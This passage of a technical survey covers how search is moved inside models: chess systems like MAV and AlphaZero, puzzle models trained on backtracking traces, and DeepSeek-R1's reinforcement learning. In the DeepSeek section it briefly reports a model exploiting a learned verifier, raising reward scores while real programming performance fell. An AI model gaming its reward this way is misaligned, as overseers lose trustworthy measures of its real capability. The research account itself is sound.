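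### The tree written out as text

Schultz and colleagues moved the search inside the model by training MAV on search trees written as text, a method other researchers had tried on number puzzles. They built each tree by expanding the five best moves to a depth of three, attached Stockfish's values to the positions, and then trimmed the trees to various sizes. They fine-tuned MAV for 20,000 steps on a mixture of 40% search trees and 60% the original kind of data.

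The prompt specifies the breadth and depth of the search. In its output, MAV first lists moves and their values as usual, then follows the leading moves to the positions they produce, evaluates those positions and uses the results to update the moves' values before choosing one. It updates them by minimax, which values a move by the player's chance of winning after the opponent's best reply. Suppose MAV first gives move A a 60% chance of winning and move B 55%. The best reply to A gives the opponent a 70% chance, so A drops to 30%. The best reply to B gives the opponent 48%, so B is worth 52% and MAV chooses it. In one example from the experiment, the model first ranked a move to d6 highest, then searched one step further along three lines and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

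On 5,980 positions from existing games, this single-run system generated a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, which shows only that the model follows the format. Elo rose as the trees grew, up to breadth 4 and depth 2, which is better evidence that the search affects its play. A tree of that size covers at most 21 positions (1 + 4 + 16), a very small search compared with 2,000 simulations.

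### Why the two curves don't settle the question

Both methods improved with more computation, but Schultz and colleagues plotted the outer search against the number of model calls and the internalised search against the number of tokens in the prompt and response. Comparing the two methods would require converting both measures to operations or elapsed time. Their main ratings table also omits the internalised-search model.

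The games also differed, because in the internal-search experiments Schultz and colleagues stopped a game once either side was ahead by 1,200 centipawns, which their formula converts to a winning probability of about 99%. They did this because the training trees did not include the quickest wins, and the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions. Since the games stopped early, the ratings do not reflect this weakness.

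The internal-search model was also fine-tuned further on trees containing Stockfish's values, while the outer search used the original MAV's estimates. Some of the internal model's strength could therefore come from better values instead of better search. Running the outer program on the fine-tuned model, with the same number of operations, would separate the two effects. Because Stockfish is a search program, both versions of MAV depended on external search during training, although the internal-search version used none during play.

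### Strong play without a search tree

Older game programs show how much strength a network keeps without tree search. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, combined a single network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the full program an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds per move and the bare network a rating of 3,055. The bare network was nearly as strong as the 3,144-rated version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion using search, but it would have scored almost nothing against the full AlphaGo Zero.

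AlphaZero applied the same method to chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) entered AlphaZero in a tournament along with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor. Both systems have a policy output, which gives each move a probability, and a value output, which estimates who will win.

| Program | Policy only | Value only | With 400 simulations |
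|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added about 450 points or more in each case, even over the stronger of the two outputs. The value output played better than the policy output in both programs, so even without search, evaluating the position after each move worked better than choosing a move directly.

Ruoss and colleagues tested how far training alone could close this gap. They took 10 million human games, had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position, and trained a 270-million-parameter network on the resulting 15.3 billion values. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Against other programs on Lichess, it reached only 2299, while the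 version of Stockfish that had labelled its data reached 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings earned against humans and against programs may not be comparable, and that programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more fully than humans do.

The network plays "without search" only in a qualified sense, because it scores one move at a time. A program has to call it for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and pick the highest score. Schultz and colleagues therefore call it an external best-of-N system. The program also checked for draws by repetition, and when the top five moves all scored above 99%, it used Stockfish to choose among them. MAV removed these aids by listing all the moves and its choice in a single output. In the tournament run by Schultz and colleagues, MAV had a rating of 2923, and the network of Ruoss and colleagues had 2926.

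It is unclear whether more scale would close the remaining gap to Stockfish. Adding layers at a fixed parameter count stopped helping at around 16 layers. Design also matters. Ruoss and colleagues note that the chess-specific networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) play better than their own networks of similar size and use fewer operations.

### Expert iteration

AlphaZero's network is strong without search partly because search produced its training data. The general method is expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced and tested on Hex. A tree search finds a good move in each position, and a network learns to predict the search's moves, including in positions that weren't in its training data. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which find better moves.

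In AlphaGo Zero, the network started with random weights and played against itself, using 1,600 simulations for every move. Suppose that in some position it gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search then tries them 400, 1,100 and 100 times. The new training target is 25%, 69% and 6%, so an update makes B more likely. Silver and colleagues minimised the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

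in which z is the winner of the game (+1 or −1), v the network's prediction of the winner, π the probabilities from the search and p the network's own. The last term keeps the weights θ small. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

Search can improve on the network's choice of move by applying the network's own evaluations to positions further ahead, where the consequences of the move are easier to see. The rules of the game also determine the winner without error, so even if the network later plays without an outer program, its skill came from search and an exact verifier.

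### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training can replace a given amount of search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved them at many stages of training and had them play with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in test-time compute at the same Elo, until the search was down to a single position.

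Whether extra training or more search takes less total compute depends on how much the model will play. If training takes C compute and search takes S per move, ten times the training adds 9C and saves 14/15 of S on every move, so it reduces total compute after about 9.6 × C/S moves. More search is therefore more efficient for a model that will answer only a few hard questions, and extra training is more efficient for one in constant use.

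Jones had expected test-time compute to improve play much more than the same amount of training compute. He explains the rate he found by noting that search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might occur. It is unclear whether the exchange rate holds elsewhere. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work by Neumann and Gros that found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but those results concern training alone. Hex on a 9×9 board is also small enough for perfect play. Jones's result applies only to replacing search during play, because all of his models learned from games played with a 64-position search.

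### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well in a single pass might only recognise patterns, or it might also compute future moves internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for such computation in Leela's policy network, using 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. The network keeps separate activations (internal numbers) for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether the activations for particular squares held information about later moves.

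The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original. If the network needed information stored at that square, it should then give the right move a lower probability. The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply had an unusually large effect. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer reduced the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%.

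Jenner and colleagues also found one component that often carries information from the square of that later move back to the square of the immediate one. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier using the activations predicted the player's next move after the reply with 92% accuracy. Together these results are good evidence of look-ahead on hard tactical puzzles, but they only show the model following a single line of play, and search involves comparing several.

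Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that the network compares alternative lines. On 609 puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also detected information about the player's moves further ahead, up to the seventh move counting both sides, although the signal there was weak.

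Even when a network looks ahead internally, the result may not reach its output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off, after each layer, the move that Leela's policy would choose. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer, but another, usually quieter, move had overtaken it by the final layer. Most of these lost solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations away from a preference for safe play, the network recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

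In 97.0% of these puzzles, Leela's value output ranked the position after the right move above the one after the chosen move. This is a generation-verification gap within one network, and an outer program that compared the two positions would correct nearly all of these errors. Because the puzzles include only failures, the figure doesn't measure the benefit in ordinary games, but it is consistent with Leela playing better when it chooses moves by its value output than by its policy.

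### Later attempts to internalise the search

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of search more directly, using networks with only about 7 million parameters. Its model, DiffuSearch, starts with blanks for its next move and for several future positions and moves, and fills them in over 20 passes, so the predicted future can influence the next move. After training on 10,000 games, DiffuSearch had a rating of 1728, compared with 1186 for an ordinary network with a 100-simulation tree search and 1075 for the same network without search.

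But the outer search had a weak verifier. The value network that guided it rated only 1028 when it chose moves alone, and with ten times as many training games the tree search improved on the policy by just 2 points. AlphaZero gained several hundred points from search, so the comparison could look very different with a better value network. Ye and colleagues did find that the form of the internal search matters. A standard left-to-right model trained on the same sequences chose Stockfish's move 27% of the time, compared with 41% for DiffuSearch. The next move comes first in those sequences, so the left-to-right model commits to it before writing out what follows. MAV avoids this by putting the final choice at the end of its search text.

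Giving general-purpose language models the same ability through reinforcement learning has proved harder. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for the quality of each move, as judged by a network trained on chess. All the models stopped improving far below expert level. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor understanding of chess before reinforcement learning began.

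A model's written reasoning may also have little to do with the move it chooses. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports that models played best after reinforcement learning if they were first trained to name the best move, but their reasoning was inconsistent with the moves they chose. Models trained instead on sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning matched their moves.

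The strongest recent result again uses expert iteration. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to a Leela network and repeatedly trained the combined model, QUEEN, on the results of its own searches. For each position, QUEEN proposes three moves and explains the position each one leads to. Another language model merges the three explanations into one account of the original position, which QUEEN learns to write directly. Over seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, compared with 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, both at high reasoning effort.

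Each of these ratings is based on only 32 games, and one round lowered QUEEN's rating by about 100 points. QUEEN needs no tree search during play, but it still depends on Leela's network to process the board position. In an early version, replacing that network with a written list of the pieces reduced the rating from 1782 to 514. Training also relied on Stockfish, which replaced bad candidate moves and filtered out merged explanations that recommended a worse move than the original.

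## Number puzzles and small models trained on search traces

Number puzzles allow a stricter comparison than the chess experiments, which measured external and internalised search in different units. A few lines of code can check any answer exactly, and a simple program can generate as many example searches as needed. The models are also small enough to train from scratch, so researchers know everything in the training data.

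In Countdown, the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, using each number once. With four numbers, the player first picks one of six pairs and one of four operations, then one of three pairs and an operation, then an operation for the last pair. That makes 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths, each three steps long. A hard Sudoku starts with about 20 of its 81 cells filled in, so solving it takes about 60 steps.

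### A search written as text

Depth-first search follows one path to its end, then returns to the most recent point that still has an untried option. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, give the example of reaching 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22. In simpler notation, and with one failed branch left out, the search runs as follows:

```
96 − 78 = 18      left: 11, 22, 18
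  22 − 11 = 11    left: 18, 11
    18 − 11 = 7   not 16
    18 + 11 = 29  not 16
  go back to      11, 22, 18
  22 / 11 = 2     left: 18, 2
    18 − 2 = 16   solved
```

Such traces include the dead end, the return and the new attempt, which are missing when a model is trained only on solutions, in this case 96 − 78 = 18, 22 / 11 = 2 and 18 − 2 = 16.

### Stream of Search

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared these two kinds of training on Countdown. They generated 500,000 searches with 12 strategies, some depth-first and some breadth-first (exploring the options at one level before going deeper). The strategies used rough guides, such as how far the sum of the remaining numbers was from the target, and solved only 57% of the problems. One model with 250 million parameters learned from these searches, including the failures, and another of the same size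 learned from a correct solution to every problem. On new problems, the search-trained model solved 51.27% and the solution-trained model 25.73%.

This comparison gave internalised search an advantage, because the solution-trained model made one short attempt while the other could write up to 4,096 tokens. With the same computation, the solution-trained model could have made many attempts, and a checker could have picked out a correct one. Gandhi and colleagues did not test that. They expected external search to be more efficient in the short term and internalised search to do better later because training can improve it.

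Fine-tuning the search-trained model on its own successful searches for three rounds added about 5 percentage points to its success rate, and reinforcement learning added about 6. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of training problems on which the original searches had failed, though a different one of the 12 strategies might have solved many of them. The models also solved about 4% of the problems that none of the strategies could solve, which is better evidence that they had gone beyond imitation.

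Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, used known solutions to improve the searches. When they gave a search-trained model the first step of a solution, it solved 73% of training problems, and with two steps it solved 92%. But the resulting texts differed from what the model would normally write, so training on them risked damaging its search ability. Moon and colleagues therefore kept part of a failed search, replaced one of its branches with the correct next step and let the model continue from there.

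After fine-tuning on these repaired searches and then reinforcement learning, the model solved 75% of problems with targets seen in training and 73% of those with new targets. Reinforcement learning without the repaired searches gave 65% and 66%. Adding a reward for reaching correct intermediate steps raised accuracy by less than 1 point. The better search therefore depended on worked solutions during training, which contain more information than an answer key.

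### The comparison at equal computation

Qin and colleagues ran the missing comparison by training models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. For each game, a backtracking model learned from depth-first search traces, and a direct-solution model learned from the same traces with the dead ends removed. The Countdown search solved 57% of 500,000 problems, so the direct-solution model had 285,000 training examples. The Sudoku search, which also used seven standard human techniques, solved 98% of three million puzzles.

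Each model then attempted 200 new puzzles. The backtracking model wrote one search of up to 4,096 tokens per puzzle. The direct-solution model wrote many independent answers, and a puzzle counted as solved if an exact check accepted any of them. Qin and colleagues compared the two models at equal numbers of operations, including the extra operations that long outputs require.

At every budget, the direct-solution model did better on Countdown and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. The direct-solution model improved by about the same amount each time its computation grew by a given factor, while the backtracking model improved less and less as its searches got longer.

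The Countdown result depended on the exact check. When majority voting replaced it, the direct-solution model did about as well as with a single attempt, partly because a puzzle can have several correct solutions that split the vote. The experiment therefore supports sampling with an exact verifier on Countdown, but gives no reason to expect the same result with a weak one.

### Copied habits and unwritten reasoning

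Qin and colleagues found two reasons for the backtracking model's poor results on Countdown. One is that a model trained to predict a search trace learns to reproduce the search's mistakes as well as its recoveries. To test this, they counted how many wrong endpoints depth-first search and the backtracking model each reached before finding a solution, and how many samples the direct-solution model needed. The backtracking model tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles where depth-first search did. The direct-solution model needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it could solve.

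They also compared which puzzles each model solved within a given number of mistakes. The Jaccard index they used divides the number of puzzles that both methods solve by the number that at least one solves. If depth-first search solves 60 puzzles and a model solves 50, including 40 of the same ones, the index is 40/70, or 0.57. The backtracking model overlapped heavily with depth-first search, and the direct-solution model overlapped much less. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies raised the backtracking model's success rate nearly to that of its training traces, but it still didn't beat the direct-solution model.

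The other reason is verbosity, because a model that has to write out every step may never learn to do some of them in its activations. Qin and colleagues removed the last search step from the training traces, so the model had to judge, without writing out the check, whether the remaining numbers could reach the target. At the largest budget, the new model solved 124 of the 200 puzzles, up from 102 for the original, which roughly matched the result of the direct-solution model. The original still solved 19 puzzles that the new model missed.

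This change closed most of the gap, so verbosity mattered. It is less clear how much of the gain came from unwritten reasoning, because shorter steps also let the model explore more branches within the same number of tokens.

### Why Sudoku came out differently

The quality of the traces explains part of the difference. The Countdown traces failed 43% of the time, and the 17-million-parameter backtracking model was already close to their success rate. Enlarging it, up to 144 million parameters, did not improve it, while the direct-solution model kept getting better. The Sudoku traces almost always succeeded, so a larger backtracking model could still improve by learning from them.

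Qin and colleagues also point to depth, the number of steps in a solution. An independent sample has to get every step right. If each step is right 90% of the time, a three-step solution succeeds 73% of the time and a 50-step solution only 0.5%. A search that can return to an earlier point doesn't have to start over after each mistake.

They tested this by making Countdown deeper and Sudoku shallower. In the deeper Countdown, the player used four numbers to make a fifth, then combined it with the remaining three to reach the final target. The direct-solution model's lead shrank, and at some budgets the backtracking model overtook it. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells reduced the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters, but the result at 17 million was unclear. Depth therefore seems to matter, but these tests don't show how much of the original difference came from depth and how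 much from trace quality.

A theoretical result in *Let Me Think!* (2025) supports long searches on some problems. The task is to find which of two points in a graph, a set of points joined by links, connects to a starting point. One chain of thought can solve this if its length grows as a fixed power of the graph's size. Assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity, matching it with chains of a fixed short length would take a number of chains that grows faster than any fixed power of the graph's size. This doesn't conflict with the Countdown result, because a complete Countdown solution fits into three steps.

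### Reinforcement learning reverses the advantage

A model trained to imitate search traces can move beyond them when it is rewarded for correct answers. Qin and colleagues continued training both Countdown models on the same problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct solutions. The backtracking model went from solving about half of the test puzzles to nearly 70%, well above the 57% success rate of the search it had copied. Its overlap with depth-first search also fell, which suggests it had changed how it searched.

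The direct-solution model improved in a different way. It now solved about 42% of the puzzles in one attempt, but it had already solved all of these within 64 samples. Its samples also became so similar that drawing more helped little.

The training method suggests why. The update compares attempts only with one another, so a problem on which every attempt fails provides no useful signal. When some attempts succeed, the update makes those solutions more likely and others less likely. This reduces the variety that sampling relies on when the model is trained to output direct solutions, since each contains only one path. A backtracking output contains many paths, and the reward can favour a search that tries several good ones. Backtracking outputs can therefore become more alike without narrowing the search inside each one.

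After reinforcement learning, a single run of the backtracking model was about as accurate on Countdown as the external system, which took many samples from the direct-solution model as it was before reinforcement learning and checked them exactly. The backtracking model had used the checker during training and no longer needed it to answer.

### How much backtracking to teach

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the question to pretrained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on synthetic solutions containing a fixed number of wrong turns and recoveries, then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows the final accuracy.

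| Puzzle | Backtracks per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| Countdown | 1 | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| Countdown | 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% |
| Countdown | 3 | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Sudoku | 1 | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| Sudoku | 10 | 0.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |

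One backtrack worked best on Countdown for all three models, while five or ten worked best on Sudoku. On an easier pattern-completion task, examples without backtracking worked best. The two zeros for the smallest Qwen model probably reflect unstable training, so the exact best number is less reliable than the general pattern.

Reinforcement learning alone failed on Sudoku. The reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for correct formatting without a correct answer. Training also failed when Cai and colleagues paired each puzzle with the search trace from a different puzzle, so the form of the examples was not enough either. They did not compare their models with parallel sampling at equal computation, so these results concern how to teach internalised search, not whether it beats an outer program.

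### Where learning breaks down

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on a simpler task. Each model received a graph with one-way links, a start and a goal, and had to name the next point on a path from the start to the goal. Small transformers learned this almost perfectly when the training graphs ruled out shortcuts and required searches of many depths.

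Saparov and colleagues also worked out how the models searched. For every point, the network stores a set of other points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If one layer has recorded that A leads to B and B leads to C, the next can record that A leads to C. The distance covered can double with every layer, so a few layers can search many steps ahead without the model writing out intermediate steps.

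However, training succeeded less often as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 points, larger models did not learn the task more reliably. Writing the search out step by step made the task easier. A three-layer model could then learn depth-first search on graphs of every size tested, though it still had more trouble with larger ones. Larger models needed fewer examples for this version but more computation in total. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that their models were very small, and that much larger ones, or training that moves gradually from easy to hard graphs, might do better.

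Newer results are more encouraging. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model on a mixture of breadth-first and depth-first searches. The task was to turn a stock of resources into a required set by applying exchange rules. On 1,000 new problems, the model produced both a valid search and a valid plan 99.2% of the time. When sampled several times, it solved 94.5% of a smaller set of problems by both search methods. These results show that a modest pretrained model can carry out a written search accurately, but they don't overturn the finding about growing graphs because the problems were small.

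Li and colleagues also located the first error in each failed search by models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. About 92% of these errors came at steps where the model had to label a state as new or already visited, and almost none came from choosing which state to explore next. When the researchers supplied only the correct label at the point of failure, the share of completely correct searches rose by 28 percentage points.

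### When the history gets in the way

A model with a long search in its context can also attend too much to earlier steps. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* using 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver assigns true or false to variables so that at least one of the three conditions in every clause is true. Their model, with about 6 million parameters, chose assignments and decided when to backtrack. Separate software worked out the consequences of each assignment and exposed contradictions.

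In this setup, the right decision depends only on the current state. If the software has exposed a contradiction, the model should go back, whatever steps led there. But a model trained on cumulative traces, which record every earlier step, can learn to rely on patterns in that record. Phua and colleagues call this history entanglement.

The researchers tested for this by finding 28,420 pairs of searches that reached the same state by different routes. The model chose the same action in only 71.4% of pairs. It solved 16.5% of puzzles with its full history and 4.8% when it saw only the puzzle and the current state.

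The repair requires the current record to contain everything the model needs, because finding many facts scattered through a long trace is unreliable. If the model retrieves each fact correctly 99% of the time, it gets all of 32 facts right only 72% of the time. The repair also restricts attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text, so that while making a decision the model can read the original puzzle and the current record, but not the records of earlier decisions.

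The model solved 93.4% of puzzles with both changes and with software showing it only the puzzle and the current state at each step. Neither change was enough alone. Randomly hiding parts of the history during training, or keeping only the last few steps, didn't work either. When the trace kept growing during the run, the model with both changes solved only 28.9%, which Phua and colleagues attribute to text positions beyond those used in training.

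Past attempts still matter after the repair. The errors that Li and colleagues found arose because the model needed information about which states it had visited. That information has to go into the current record, where the model can use it without processing the whole search again.

For pretrained language models, Phua and colleagues suggest clearing the context and rebuilding a short record of the current state before each decision, but they did not test this. This approach would also reintroduce an outer program, at least to manage the record. Their own model relied on outside software to find contradictions and solved almost nothing without it. The model also did not learn to recognise a hopeless position before a contradiction appeared, which is the harder and more useful kind of verification.

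### What a transformer can represent and what it learns

Transformers can represent several search algorithms despite these failures. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that suitable weights exist. A three-layer transformer can choose at random among unexplored states, or choose the one whose parent has the highest value. A 12-layer transformer can carry out UCT, a selection rule similar to the one in the outer chess search.

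The proof builds the weights by hand. For the simpler search, one layer marks the visited states, the next finds the unexplored ones and looks up their parents' values, and the last picks the highest. The construction uses a simplified transformer and assumes that something outside the model supplies the available moves and their values. The network must also be wider for longer searches. With T steps and at most B options at each, the two constructions need widths of 10 + TB and 26 + 7TB. For 50 steps with two options each, the widths are 110 and 726.

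Kim and colleagues state that the existence of such weights doesn't mean training will find them. In the 3-SAT experiments, an ordinary transformer solved 93.0% of puzzles after training on 100,000 separate examples, each pairing a state with the right action, so its architecture could represent a good rule. But the same architecture learned a much worse rule from cumulative traces, even though those traces contained the information it needed.

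When Kim and colleagues trained transformers on example searches, the models matched the overall performance of the algorithms they imitated. But for the more complex algorithms, the models often chose individual steps with different probabilities than the algorithms did. The models handled somewhat longer searches and deeper trees than those in training, but did worse as the difference grew.

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, to find a target academic paper by moving through a tree of linked papers. The original model found the target in 26% of runs alone and 29% with an outer UCT search. The fine-tuned model found it in 50% alone and 55% with the outer search. Fine-tuning helped far more than adding the outer search, whose 5-point advantage after fine-tuning was smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 8 points. But the training examples came from another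 language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, using that same outer search.

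## Reasoning learned by reinforcement and the verifier in training

The models in the puzzle experiments were mostly trained on written-out searches before reinforcement learning improved on them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a large language model that had learned to check its work and backtrack without that first stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two main models. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token, and learned by reinforcement alone. R1 went through several further rounds of training, partly to make its reasoning readable. Both models answer in one continuous run without an outer program or a second model, and the verifier was used only during training.

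### Rewarding the final answer

R1-Zero was trained on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. At each training step, it generated 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program rewarded an attempt if the final answer matched the answer key or the code passed its test cases. It also rewarded placing the reasoning and the answer between the right markers, but it did not score the content of the reasoning.

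The update then scored attempt i against the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 attempts. Leaving the formatting reward aside, suppose one attempt in 16 is right. It scores about +3.9, and each wrong attempt scores about −0.26. If eight are right, the scores are +1 and −1, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

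DeepSeek kept the model from changing too quickly by limiting each update and adding a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy. But DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over 10,400 steps.

This scheme doesn't directly reward length or checking, but both can become more common if they tend to accompany correct answers. Suppose eight of the 16 attempts include a check and five of those are correct, while only three of the eight without a check are correct. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5. Attempts with a check score +0.25 on average and those without score −0.25, so the update makes checking slightly more likely. Over thousands of such updates, the model can go from checking occasionally to checking regularly.

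### Longer reasoning and more checking

R1-Zero's outputs grew steadily longer during training. DeepSeek's researchers counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and these became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90% to 95% early on. Accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

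Word counts show only that the style changed. A change in the training set-up gives somewhat better evidence that the extra text was useful. At step 8,200 DeepSeek raised the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both average length and accuracy jumped. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because no second model continued under the old limit. Use of "wait" also surged at about this point, so the higher limit may explain part of what DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

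It is also unclear how much of this behaviour was new. The researchers acknowledge that the base model's training text included much mathematical reasoning and many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so reinforcement learning may have amplified habits the base model already had. To test this, they applied the same method to Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 updates, it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME, the American high-school competition, compared with 7.9% for the version trained to follow instructions. The improvement therefore didn't require examples of o1's reasoning, although the model may still have seen people correcting themselves in ordinary web text.

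Results still depended on the base model. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve meaningfully on AIME because they began to repeat themselves as their outputs grew longer. DeepSeek saw gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. The success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that specialised mathematical training can partly make up for a smaller size.

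### One answer or a vote among many

R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A majority vote among 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The table compares single answers with a vote among 64 answers for R1 and several other models. The "distilled" models are smaller ones that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 samples generated with R1. Qwen2.5-32B-Zero learned by reinforcement without those samples.

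| Model | One answer | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |

On a larger set of competition problems from 2024, GPT-4o, which wasn't trained to reason through reinforcement learning, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens, and R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793. Voting among 16 of GPT-4o's answers used more tokens than one run of R1 but barely improved GPT-4o's score. DeepSeek's researchers attribute this to the fact that separate samples can't build on one another. That is plausible, but GPT-4o and R1 also have different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

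R1 still gained seven points on AIME 2024 from voting, so its internal search had not made outside sampling redundant. With voting, R1 solved 26 of the 30 problems. At least one of 64 samples was correct on 27 problems (90.0%), so a perfect verifier choosing among the same samples could have solved only one more.

The 7-billion-parameter distilled model gained far more from voting, and with 64 answers it did better than a single run of R1, but it used more computation. If the outputs were equally long, the 64 runs would need about 12 times as many operations as one run of R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token.

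These scores are out of date because current reasoning models are far stronger and can prove theorems at research level, as a later section describes. The training recipe is still in use. According to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, long reasoning examples, distillation and reinforcement learning from checkable answers recur in Kimi K1.5, Qwen3, Magistral and other model families. Newer systems also train in software environments where the model can call tools, which R1 couldn't do.

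### Why DeepSeek gave up step-level verifiers and tree search

DeepSeek tried both established ways to guide a search from outside the model. One was the process reward model, which scores each step, but it was hard to define a step in general reasoning. It was also hard to judge whether a step was correct, because automatic labels were often unsatisfactory and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. Once a learned verifier supplied the reward, the model learned to exploit it, so DeepSeek would have had to keep retraining the verifier.

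The researchers had direct evidence of this last problem from another learned verifier, which scored helpfulness. As training went on, the verifier's scores rose while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. R1 does use learned rewards for general conversation, but DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

DeepSeek tried a tree search modeled on AlphaZero's. The model divided its answers into marked steps, a value model guided a Monte Carlo tree search through them, and DeepSeek then trained both models on the results. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every point, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node. With that limit, the search got stuck on mediocre lines of reasoning. DeepSeek could not reproduce AlphaZero's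 cycle of improvement because it could not train a good enough value model for partial solutions.

These are reasons against using the two methods in large-scale training, and the researchers say that their failures don't prove the methods can't work. They found step-level verifiers useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and they expected tree search with an already trained value model to help when the model answers questions. They objected to improving the verifier and the model together, which was resource-intensive and unstable. They give no scores for either attempt, so it is hard to tell how close they came to succeeding.

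### The argument that training can absorb the search

In the same month, Xiang and colleagues made a theoretical case for putting the search inside the model. They call the exploratory reasoning behind a solution "Meta Chain-of-Thought".

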